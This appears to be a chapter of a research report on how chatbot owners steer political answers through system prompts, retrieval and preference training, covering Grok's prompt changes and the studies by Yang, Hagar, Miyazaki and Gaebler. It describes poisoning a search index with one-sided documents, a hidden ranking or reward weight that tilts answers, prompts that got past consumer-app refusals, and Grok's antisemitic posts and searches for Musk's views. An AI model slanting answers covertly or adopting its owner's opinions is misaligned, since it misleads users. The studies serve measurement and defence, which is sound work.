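The prompts of this period also contained rules meant to produce balance. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes one version, which required sources representing all parties to a controversy and warned of bias in both the media and posts by X users. The prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they had empirical evidence. It also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format and give a non-partisan answer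 instead. These rules fit xAI's stated aim of truth-seeking, although the warnings about the media match Musk's complaints.

### The New York Times analysis

Screenshots show that particular answers changed, but people tend to share the most striking ones. The New York Times made a more systematic comparison, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political*. Times reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated the behaviour of earlier versions by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

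With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". With the prompt of 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

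Some of Grok's new answers closely followed Musk's opinions. WBUR (2025) describes an example from the Times's reporting. When a user asked for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, according to a passage FlowingData quotes from the Times article. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Of the 41 answers, then, at least 21 moved right, about 14 moved left and only a handful stayed where they were.

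Grok's answers also shifted unevenly between May and July. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. The gap between Grok's economic and social answers grew over the period.

The Times interpreted the leftward movement as a possible limit on Musk's control. One possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The personas in Bućan and colleagues' experiment stated the positions the model should hold, whereas xAI's prompts mostly described how Grok should treat evidence and authority. A model told to distrust the media and reason independently still needs a position on abortion, and it may take a left-leaning one from its training. If so, xAI could have moved the social answers too by naming the positions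 it wanted, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its claim of neutrality.

These counts show only the direction of each change, not its size, so 21 small shifts would count for more than 14 large ones. The test also left out the threads of posts that the model responds to on X. It could therefore measure how a prompt affects answers to plain political questions, but not the interaction with users' posts that xAI blamed for the events of 8 July.

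The Times also put its questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public bot's editorial instructions. This version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. A strong conservative lean trained into the weights should have appeared here too, so its absence indicates that most of the public bot's rightward tilt in mid-2025 came from the prompt.

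Musk's comments suggest the same. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the underlying model). In the same post, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained of how hard it was to avoid both "woke" answers and "MechaHitler", and said that the next foundation model should be much better. The Times's finding applies only to the models of that summer. The later Grok 4.7, which favoured Republicans in the midterm test, had different weights.

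### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, as he describes in *Grok* (2025). He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and requested a one-word answer. The visible reasoning, a running text that the model generates before its reply, showed a search of X for posts from Musk's account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". Grok then answered "Israel".

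Other users saw Grok run the same kind of search for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. In a test by the news agency AFP, reported in SpaceDaily, Grok consulted polls on the New York mayoral election and then searched Musk's posts. It found none about the race, but still said that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's proposal for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most of AFP's tests, Grok did not refer to Musk.

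Willison found no sign of a hidden instruction that would explain this behavior. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt required sources that represented all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok connected the prompt's description of it as "Grok 4 built by xAI" with information from its training that Musk owns xAI, and so looked for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own.

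Grok's response to a small change in the question supports this explanation. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides, though he had asked for one word. The new wording didn't ask for Grok's own view, so the model had less reason to look for one. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

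xAI gave essentially the same explanation on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", it said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what the company or Musk might have said and align itself with that. The company had already added a comment to the prompt to the effect that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before* (2025) reports, the comment also promised "a fix to the underlying model".

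In the meantime, xAI changed the prompt again. One new rule required Grok's responses to come from its "independent analysis", not from beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second rule addressed an after-effect of the antisemitic posts. Removing the faulty instructions on 8 July had stopped the original behaviour, but the posts had already spread across the web. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" posts and repeated the name. The new rule, quoted in Willison (2025), barred Grok from searching for information about its own identity or preferences and from trusting outside sources on them. xAI later extended the search ban to cases where users explicitly requested a search.

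Musk and X continued to promote Grok on its politics when xAI released a test version of Grok 4.20 in early 2026. They advertised it as the least "politically correct" chatbot, and Musk shared examples of its "non woke" answers alongside competitors' answers, Fox News reported. A new model can come with new weights as well as a new prompt, so readers cannot tell from such examples which of the two made the difference.

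## Choosing what the chatbot retrieves

An owner can also shift a chatbot's political answers by controlling which documents it reads before it replies. Grok's softened answers about Musk in February 2025, and its searches for Musk's posts that July, were early signs of this.

### From a question to a handful of documents

Retrieval has five steps, and an owner can intervene at each one. The system writes a search query, looks for matches in an index of documents, ranks them, selects a few, and gives those to the model along with the user's question.

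If a user asks "Should immigration be reduced?", the chatbot has to turn the question into search terms. "Immigration effect on wages" and "immigration labour shortages" will bring up different pages, so the chatbot's owner can tilt the evidence by telling it what to search for.

The index is the stock of documents that a search can return. A web index consists of pages that automated programs called crawlers have collected, and a website can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. A source list narrows the index to approved sites or removes unwanted ones. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an assistant, built by the nonprofit VoteMate, that answers questions about a voter's ballot from a list of nonpartisan sources, including Democracy Works' election data, the reference site Ballotpedia and Congress.gov. An owner can also add to the index,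 for example by paying publishers for their articles or by including an encyclopedia that it controls.

Next, the search ranks the matching documents. In the system that Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, built for their experiments, a small model converts the question and each document into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the documents closest to the question rank highest. This ranking takes no account of which side a document supports, so the top results may all agree with each other. An owner who wants to favour certain sites can add a weight to the relevance score:

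score = relevance + weight

If a page from a favoured site has a relevance of 0.78 and an added weight of 0.05, its score of 0.83 puts it above a page with a relevance of 0.81 and no added weight. A user would be unlikely to notice, since both pages are about the right subject.

Only a few documents reach the model. Yang and colleagues' system retrieved 50, treated the top 20 as candidates and gave the model five, so replacing one document changed a fifth of the evidence. Some chatbots instead show the model a list of titles and short extracts and let it choose which pages to open.

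In the last step, the model writes an answer from the question, the documents and its instructions. An owner can tell it to weigh the arguments on both sides, or to rely on the documents alone, which ties the answer more closely to the search results.

### Documents that are true but one-sided

Yang and colleagues measured how far the mix of documents can move a model's answers when the documents are accurate. They used 210 contested questions, five on each of 42 topics, and an index of about 52,000 documents. They then added two to seven documents per topic, giving one version of the index only documents that supported the proposition in question and another only documents that opposed it.

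A language model wrote the added documents from sources. Two people checked 252 of the 588 and concluded that all 252 made verifiable claims, were supported by their sources and argued for the intended side. Yang and colleagues present the experiment as an attack by an outsider who plants documents in someone else's index. A company that runs its own index could get the same mix by choosing which documents to include.

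They describe the size of each change as a share of the documents for and against a topic:

share = n / (N + n)

Here n is the number of added documents and N is the number of existing documents for or against. Adding seven documents to a topic that had 30 gives a share of 7/37, or 18.9%, which was also the average share at the highest level they tested. The additions made up less than 1% of the whole index, 294 documents out of about 52,000.

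A separate AI model scored the stance of each answer, and the researchers averaged the scores, leaving out refusals. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers and the average share was 6.4%, the average score was +0.115 with additions that supported the proposition and −0.129 with additions that opposed it. At 18.9%, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by about 37 in every 100. In a separate test without added documents, the score was +0.043.

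The added documents had this effect even though they were, on average, a minority of those the model received. At the highest level, the model's five documents included an average of 1.7 supporting additions, or 1.4 opposing ones.

The researchers repeated the test at the 18.9% level with four models from other companies. All four moved in the direction of the added documents:

| Model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
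|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 |

Changing which side the additions supported therefore moved three of the models by about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. Gemma moved by about 0.4, and the opposing documents barely moved it. Gemma also had the most blocked answers and refusals, up to 18 of 210 in one condition, but that does not obviously explain the difference.

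These figures probably overstate the effect on a consumer chatbot. The researchers instructed the models to answer in three to five sentences, to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse just because the evidence was limited. A commercial chatbot can usually also draw on its training and answer at greater length, but an owner who wanted the full effect could give it the same instructions. The experiment also used only English and a single retrieval system.

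### Balancing the evidence

The same paper tests a way to remove the slant. A small classifier labels each candidate document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system selects the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one. If the top 20 candidates don't contain enough of one kind, the system searches down to rank 50. If there are still too few, it fills the remaining places by rank alone, so the selection is no longer balanced.

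The researchers combined this rule with an instruction that warned the model that its material might be one-sided and asked it to weigh the best evidence from both sides. They also tested the rule and the instruction separately. At a share of 18.9%, Claude Opus 4.8's scores were:

| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
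| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral, and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction had a modest effect by itself because it could not supply arguments that were missing from the documents.

Choosing documents for variety worked less well than choosing them by side. Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that penalises a document for resembling those already selected. With opposing documents added, it selected only slightly fewer of them than the balancing rule did (0.90 per question against 0.99), yet its score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the balancing rule. Two articles can argue quite differently for the same conclusion, and a method based only on content will count them as varied.

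Balancing adds little time, since labelling 20 documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. In the test without added documents, AI graders gave the balanced answers 4.5 out of 5 for coverage of the arguments, compared with 4.0 without balancing.

The rule depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a side. The classifier correctly identified the stance of roughly nine in ten added documents, and most of its errors confused support with opposition. Equal numbers don't suit every question, because two documents on each side would make a settled factual matter look open. An owner could also set an uneven quota, such as four supporting documents and one opposing one, and each answer would still appear to consider both sides.

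### What the model keeps from its sources

A model given an evenly balanced set of articles still has to select what to repeat. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, using 1,907 questions about US political news. For each question, the models received three articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. Each article alone contained enough information to answer the question.

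The researchers split the material into about 71,400 single facts and identified those that appeared in only one of the three accounts. Among these, they looked for slanted facts, which are true statements whose inclusion could sway a reader's interpretation. They then calculated what share of each article's slanted facts appeared in the model's answer. If the right-leaning article contributed five such facts and the answer repeated three, the rate for the right was 60%.

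Every model reproduced many of the slanted facts. Llama-2-7B, for instance, reproduced 55% of those from the left, 57% of those from the centre and 60% of those from the right. All four models in the main comparison reproduced a larger share from the right than from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but chance could explain each of these gaps.

The researchers found a different pattern when they tested six newer and larger models on 500 of the questions. All six repeated slanted facts from the left-leaning article least often, and from either the centre or the right-leaning article most often. Qwen3-32B, for example, repeated 51% from the left, 64% from the right and 65% from the centre. Each rate has a margin of error of five or six points, so some of these gaps may be chance. Still, the results suggest that a model's left lean on questionnaires is a poor guide to which facts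 it will repeat from a set of news articles.

The labels are uncertain because people who judged whether a fact was slanted agreed only moderately, and an automatic system labelled most of the collection. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models select among facts than that they favour one side. An owner also cannot easily stop this selection with an instruction. When the researchers told Qwen2-7B to be neutral, slanted facts fell from 10.0% to 6.7% of its answers, but its coverage of the neutral facts also fell, from 54% to 43%.

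A sentence about the user can change which sources a model picks from identical search results. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) put five questions about the 2026 midterms to six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each question came with ten fixed search results: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers, three from right-leaning publishers, and one article that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. In most trials, the model also received a one-sentence memory about the user, like those chatbots save from earlier conversations.

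When the chatbot had a memory that the user liked a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. For a right-leaning publisher, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers that cited it near the top rose from 24% to 78%.

Memories about politics had smaller effects. Without any memory, all six models cited more left-leaning than right-leaning publishers among their first three sources. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the balance to the right, equivalent to replacing roughly one source in every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved it slightly to the left, but this shift could be due to chance. Hagar suggests that the models' existing lean may have left them less room to move left.

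Citations shifted to the right about as much as with the Republican memory when the models instead had a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This second memory also made Claude Opus 5.5 cite the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited those articles. An answer may cite an article to correct it, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement.

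Saved memories and system prompts both reach the model as text, so an owner could probably change citations for every user by writing a preference for a publisher into the prompt. But Hagar measured only which sources the models cited, and a change in citations doesn't always come with a change in slant. The Algorithms+Elections Project's study of real ChatGPT accounts found a change in slant without a substantial change in sources. When participants asked the same questions with memory on and off, the answers with memory on were closer to the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Real memories seldom mention a favourite newspaper, which may be why the sources didn't change much.

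### When open websites fill the gap

The supply of documents can favour a party even if no owner intends it. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) argue this in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, a study of Japan's February 2026 general election. In the last week of the campaign, they sent 36,300 queries to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search on. Each query described an invented voter by sex, region and type of area, and asked which of eleven parties to support. Most also included the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues.

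The voter's opinion mattered far more than anything else in the description. When a voter gave no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in 0% to 7% of answers. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the party's share rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning opinions on defence spending, a proposed espionage law and corporate donations had similar effects. The main exceptions were economic opinions. Support for a lower consumption tax changed the party's share by no more than about seven points in any model.

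Policy alone does not account for this, because at least one other party, most consistently the Social Democratic Party, shared each of the Communists' left-leaning positions. Miyazaki and Hall point instead to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks much like a commercial news site. Japan's newspaper publishers' association reported in 2025 that major newspapers had put up barriers to AI crawlers. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42% of its answers, and the Communist site was its second most cited. In a separate test, the models sometimes classified party news pages as news media, and switching on web search did not consistently help. The researchers accept that the label is debatable for *Akahata*.

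The explanation fits some models better than others. The two versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers, which they could evidently still read, yet they produced some of the largest increases for the Communists. Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March with search switched off. The effect of left-leaning opinions became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as expected if search results were responsible. In GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the effect was as strong as before or slightly stronger.

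Newer models gave a similar result. Left-leaning opinions raised the Communists' share in GPT-5.4 by 56 points with search on and 60 with it off, and in Claude Opus 4.6 by 43 and 42 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 questions without search, so its results can't be compared in this way. Live retrieval therefore seems to explain a large part of the effect in two of the models and little of it in several others. The party's open website may have influenced those models through their training data, but the experiment did not test this.

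Three competing American companies probably did not all want to help the same Japanese party. To the extent that the result came from which web pages were open, the companies caused it only by letting their search systems use whatever was available.

The study also directly tested the effect of adding a source by comparing a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that searched only the web with one that searched both the web and X. With X included, its posts became the most cited source, ahead of the business newspaper *Nikkei*, but the recommendations hardly changed. The left-wing party Reiwa gained the most, 1.9 percentage points, while the governing Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 and the Communists 1.0. The net movement was slightly to the left, although many people expect material from X to push answers to the right. Adding a source can evidently change a chatbot's citations a lot without changing its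 stance much, especially if the new source contains views from every side.

### Voting advice in 479 American races

In the Convovo study of the 2026 midterms, the two models' opposite recommendations came with quite different sources. Convovo ran the main test on 21 October through the companies' APIs, with each company's own web search switched on. The question contained only the name of the race, without a list of candidates, and the researchers asked it three times for each of 479 races. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the totals from the public data:

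| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Answers naming the model's preferred party | 1,082 (Democratic) | 952 (Republican) |

The widely reported figures of 97% and 92% are based only on answers that named a Democratic or Republican candidate. GPT named a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican in 66%.

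The models often kept to these preferences in districts where the other party dominates. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok's search results included X for 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide for 39%, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action for 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Such partnerships may make an outlet's articles easier for a chatbot to use, but the overlap does not show that they determined which sources GPT cited.

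The match between sources and recommendations also doesn't prove that the sources produced the recommendations. A model that already favours Republicans may write search queries that lead to conservative voter guides. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, cites a TechCrunch interview with Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, who considers the choice of search terms more important than the recommendations themselves. Parikh thinks this choice reflects implicit values that could also affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

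Switching search off could in principle separate the two explanations. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. In a larger test of all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. But this test also changed the question by giving the model the candidates' names and parties. As 林 points out, the refusals could come from the missing search results, the new wording or both.

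Grok's refusals suggest that search makes it more willing to name someone, but they don't show whom it would have named without the conservative sources. A more informative test would keep the question the same and replace the search results with a fixed, balanced set, as Hagar did.

Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, even though the researchers had not written a system prompt. They could not read or remove this text. Begeek describes it as hidden instructions in some requests, whereas 林 reports it for all of them. It may only explain how to use the search tool, or it may include rules about which sources to prefer. Either way, the researchers were testing the model together with text its owner had added, rather than the model alone.

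OpenAI's objection that the API does not represent ChatGPT is partly fair, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around those refusals in later tests, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. This indicates that the preference exists in the consumer products too, but most users will never try to bring it out.

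### Speed, reversal and what citations reveal

A new source list or ranking weight can affect the first search after the owner installs it, and the owner can reverse the change just as quickly by restoring the old list or weight. Changes to the supply of documents take longer. A licensing deal requires negotiation, and after a newspaper stops blocking crawlers, they still have to collect its pages.

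Outsiders can sometimes tell from a search product's answers when it changed. States United's *AI and Elections* found that around 2 February 2026, Google's AI began to replace written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions than for others. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, it cited accuracy but also described an effort to make AI search more profitable. That explanation is no more dependable than Grok's accounts of its own prompt. A change to the list of sources would be harder to notice than this one because it would not alter the format of the answers.

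Citations make retrieval more visible than most of an owner's other choices. A reader can open the cited pages, check whether they support the answer and notice if they all come from one side. Researchers can count the cited sites across thousands of answers, as Miyazaki and Hall did. But chatbots differ in how often they link to sources. In that study, both versions of Grok included links in every answer, GPT-5 Mini in 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 0.1%, even though it had search switched on.

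A list of citations also leaves out pages that the system excluded or ranked too low, and pages that the model read but didn't cite. If a chatbot never cites a newspaper, the owner may have blacklisted it, the newspaper may have blocked the crawler, or the model may have passed over its articles in the results. If a site appears unusually often, the cause may be a ranking weight, an instruction, the wording of the search query, or the amount of material that the site publishes for free. An outsider would need the search queries and the full ranked results, as well as the finished answer, to tell these causes apart.

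## Rater guidelines and rewards in preference training

System prompts and source lists affect a chatbot only while they are in place. Preference training changes the model's weights, so its effects can appear even when a developer uses the model through the API without political instructions. The owner controls this stage mainly through the rater guidelines. Some guidance of this kind is public, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but xAI's instructions to its raters became known through a news investigation.

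### From a written rule to a reward

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give more space to the case for lower immigration. It adds a line to its guidelines telling raters to prefer answers that discuss the effects of immigration on wages and housing. Raters then compare two answers to "Should immigration be reduced?" Answer A covers wages and housing and favours a cut, while Answer B concentrates on labour shortages and opposes one. More raters now choose A, whatever their own views on immigration. The rule doesn't name a side, so someone reading the guidelines could easily miss its effect.

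The company collects thousands of such pairs and uses them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Developers usually base this training on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in this form, where r is the reward:

P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

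Only the gap between the rewards matters, since adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = ln[1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))]

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher, and large when the reward model has the order wrong. Over many ratings of the same two answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the raters' choices. If the new guideline makes 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is

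r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The reward model then scores answers that no rater has seen. The ratings record which answer raters preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to reward any mention of housing costs, or a restrictive conclusion on any subject.

An experiment on gender bias shows that biased ratings can affect a chatbot's answers on subjects the ratings didn't cover. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) reversed the preferences in a growing share of pairs of job recommendations, so that the stereotyped recommendation was preferred. They trained ordinary reward models on 400 of these pairs and used the models to choose training answers for a chatbot. The more preferences they reversed, the more often the chatbot matched men and women with stereotypical jobs. It also became more likely to choose films based on the viewer's gender,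 although none of the altered ratings concerned films.

### How training amplifies a preference

Next, the company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher rewards. If it pursued reward alone, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the standard version. With λ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

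average reward − λ × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the trained model gives every answer the same probability as before, and it grows as the two models diverge. This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / λ).

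For two answers, this becomes

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / λ].

If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B, and λ is 0.5, the new odds are exp(0.85 / 0.5), or about 5.4 to 1. The chatbot now gives A about 84% of the time, although only 70% of raters preferred it. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Odds of A over B | Share of answers that are A |
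|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, a chatbot can thus end up almost always giving the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. The result also depends on the starting model. A chatbot that originally gave A only one time in ten would give it 38% of the time with λ at 0.5, so the same guideline can leave one model leaning right and another still leaning left. Real training only approximates the exact solution, and real answers differ in more than their politics, but the calculation shows why the split among raters is a poor guide to the split in the final answers.

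Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Rearranging the exact solution expresses an answer's reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

reward = λ × ln(new probability / starting probability) + c

The term c is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can then train the chatbot directly on the rated pairs with

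loss = ln[1 + exp(−λ × m)],

where m is the logarithm of the new odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, divided by the starting odds. With the same ratings and penalty, the ideal result is again 5.4 to 1. DPO saves a stage of training but reproduces the slant in the ratings just as faithfully, and the PoliTune project used it deliberately to give models a political lean.

### What xAI and Anthropic reward

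xAI employs people it calls "AI tutors" to review Grok's answers. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents that described their work. According to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, the instructions had tutors look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The onboarding documents ruled out answers that "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". They also warned against presenting both sides of a debate as having merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also draws on Business Insider, adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

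xAI could defend this as part of its stated aim of truth-seeking, since earlier versions of Grok had leaned left. But these instructions name faults associated with one side. If tutors mark down progressive clichés and let conservative ones pass, two equally poor answers will receive different rewards. The rule against false balance can work in either direction, because the tutor has to decide which debates really have two sides. A tutor who applied it to climate science would probably move Grok to the left.

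Judging what is true is also hard. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people. It is unknown whether xAI used any of this material.

The documents show what xAI asked of its tutors, but not how much their ratings changed the model. Grok's business version gave fairly neutral answers in the New York Times's test that summer, which suggests that the effect was limited. Political ratings may have been a small part of the training, or they may have moved a left-leaning model only as far as the middle.

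Anthropic describes a different aim. Fortune (2025) reports that the company said in November 2025 it had been training Claude to have traits of "even-handedness" since early 2024. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, describes the goal as passing an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a political view so well that people who hold it would recognise it as their own. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company uses "character training", which rewards Claude for responses that reflect a set of values and traits, including treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company then adds explicit instructions on neutrality to Claude.ai's system prompt.

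Anthropic checks the outcome with its paired-prompt test, which covers single exchanges about US politics (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic uses both training and prompting, so the scores don't show how much the training contributed. The test also applies the same standard that the company trains for. Claude Opus 4.8 often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test, which used open questions and did not include Anthropic's system prompt.

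### A political weight that can be turned up or down

Changing a guideline usually means collecting new ratings, and the owner can't be sure what the new reward model has learned. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward that avoids both problems by scoring each kind of behaviour separately. A company could use such a reward to adjust its chatbot's political leaning.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 break down Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items. Each item defines one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and a scale for scoring it. The first version included an item for political balance. The researchers replaced it with two items, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments, because an answer that argues both sides well would get the same balance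 score as one that argues neither.

Many of the items rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used 89 of them. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

To set the initial weights, they had a model read the constitution and rank sets of answers from best to worst, then chose the weights that best predicted the rankings. This step used a version of the Bradley-Terry model extended from pairs to longer lists. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, using each model as its own grader.

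To change the politics, they left the other weights alone and applied this adjustment:

new reward = old reward + (b / 2) × s × (conservative score − liberal score)

Here b is the political setting, and s is the standard deviation of the old rewards, which keeps the settings comparable between models. For example, suppose s is 1. One answer has a liberal score of 3, a conservative score of 1 and an old reward of 2.5. A second answer has the opposite scores and an old reward of 1.5. With b at zero, the first answer has the higher reward. Raising b to 1 lowers the first answer's reward to 1.5 and increases the second's to 2.5, so the second is now preferred. The researchers tried settings from −3 to +3, plus two extremes at which political lean took priority over everything else.

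The researchers tested the method on 2,000 questions about 25 US political topics, phrased in left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral ways. Most were similar to "What do you think about X?" For each of 1,000 training questions, they had the model write several answers that differed in how strongly they argued each side, such as a brief progressive case next to a well-developed conservative one. They used the adjusted reward to pick the best answer from each set, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Only the choice of answers changed between settings.

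The training questions came from 18 topics, including immigration, taxation and policing. The researchers kept seven others out of training: abortion, climate and energy, free speech, gender and sexuality, guns, race and inequality, and religion. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated the political lean of new answers from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

Raising the political setting made all three models more conservative, including on the seven topics they had not trained on. Their answers covered a range comparable to that of the existing commercial and open models the researchers tested on the same questions, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range. An owner may therefore be able to change a chatbot's stance on guns without training it on examples about guns, but may also change its answers on abortion unintentionally when adjusting those on taxation.

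Other behaviour changed much less. The political setting had little effect on how much the models helped with harmful requests, and their scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some models fell below their original scores. Increasing the reward for helpfulness, however, made some models more liberal, especially Gemma when the political setting was strongly conservative.

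The method's main limit is that it selects from prepared answers. In full reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers throughout training and can discover ones that score well for the wrong reasons. Gaebler and colleagues left open whether the dial would work as cleanly there. The owner also doesn't control behaviour missing from the rubric, which could change as a side effect. The researchers trained each model only once at each setting, and measured lean by having an AI judge predict which Americans would like the answer more.

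The constitution was the same at every setting, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A company could therefore publish its principles in full and still choose its chatbot's politics through private weights. Gaebler and colleagues released theirs and argue that explicit weights make such choices easier to inspect, but outsiders benefit only if the owner discloses the weights.

### Lean that nobody ordered

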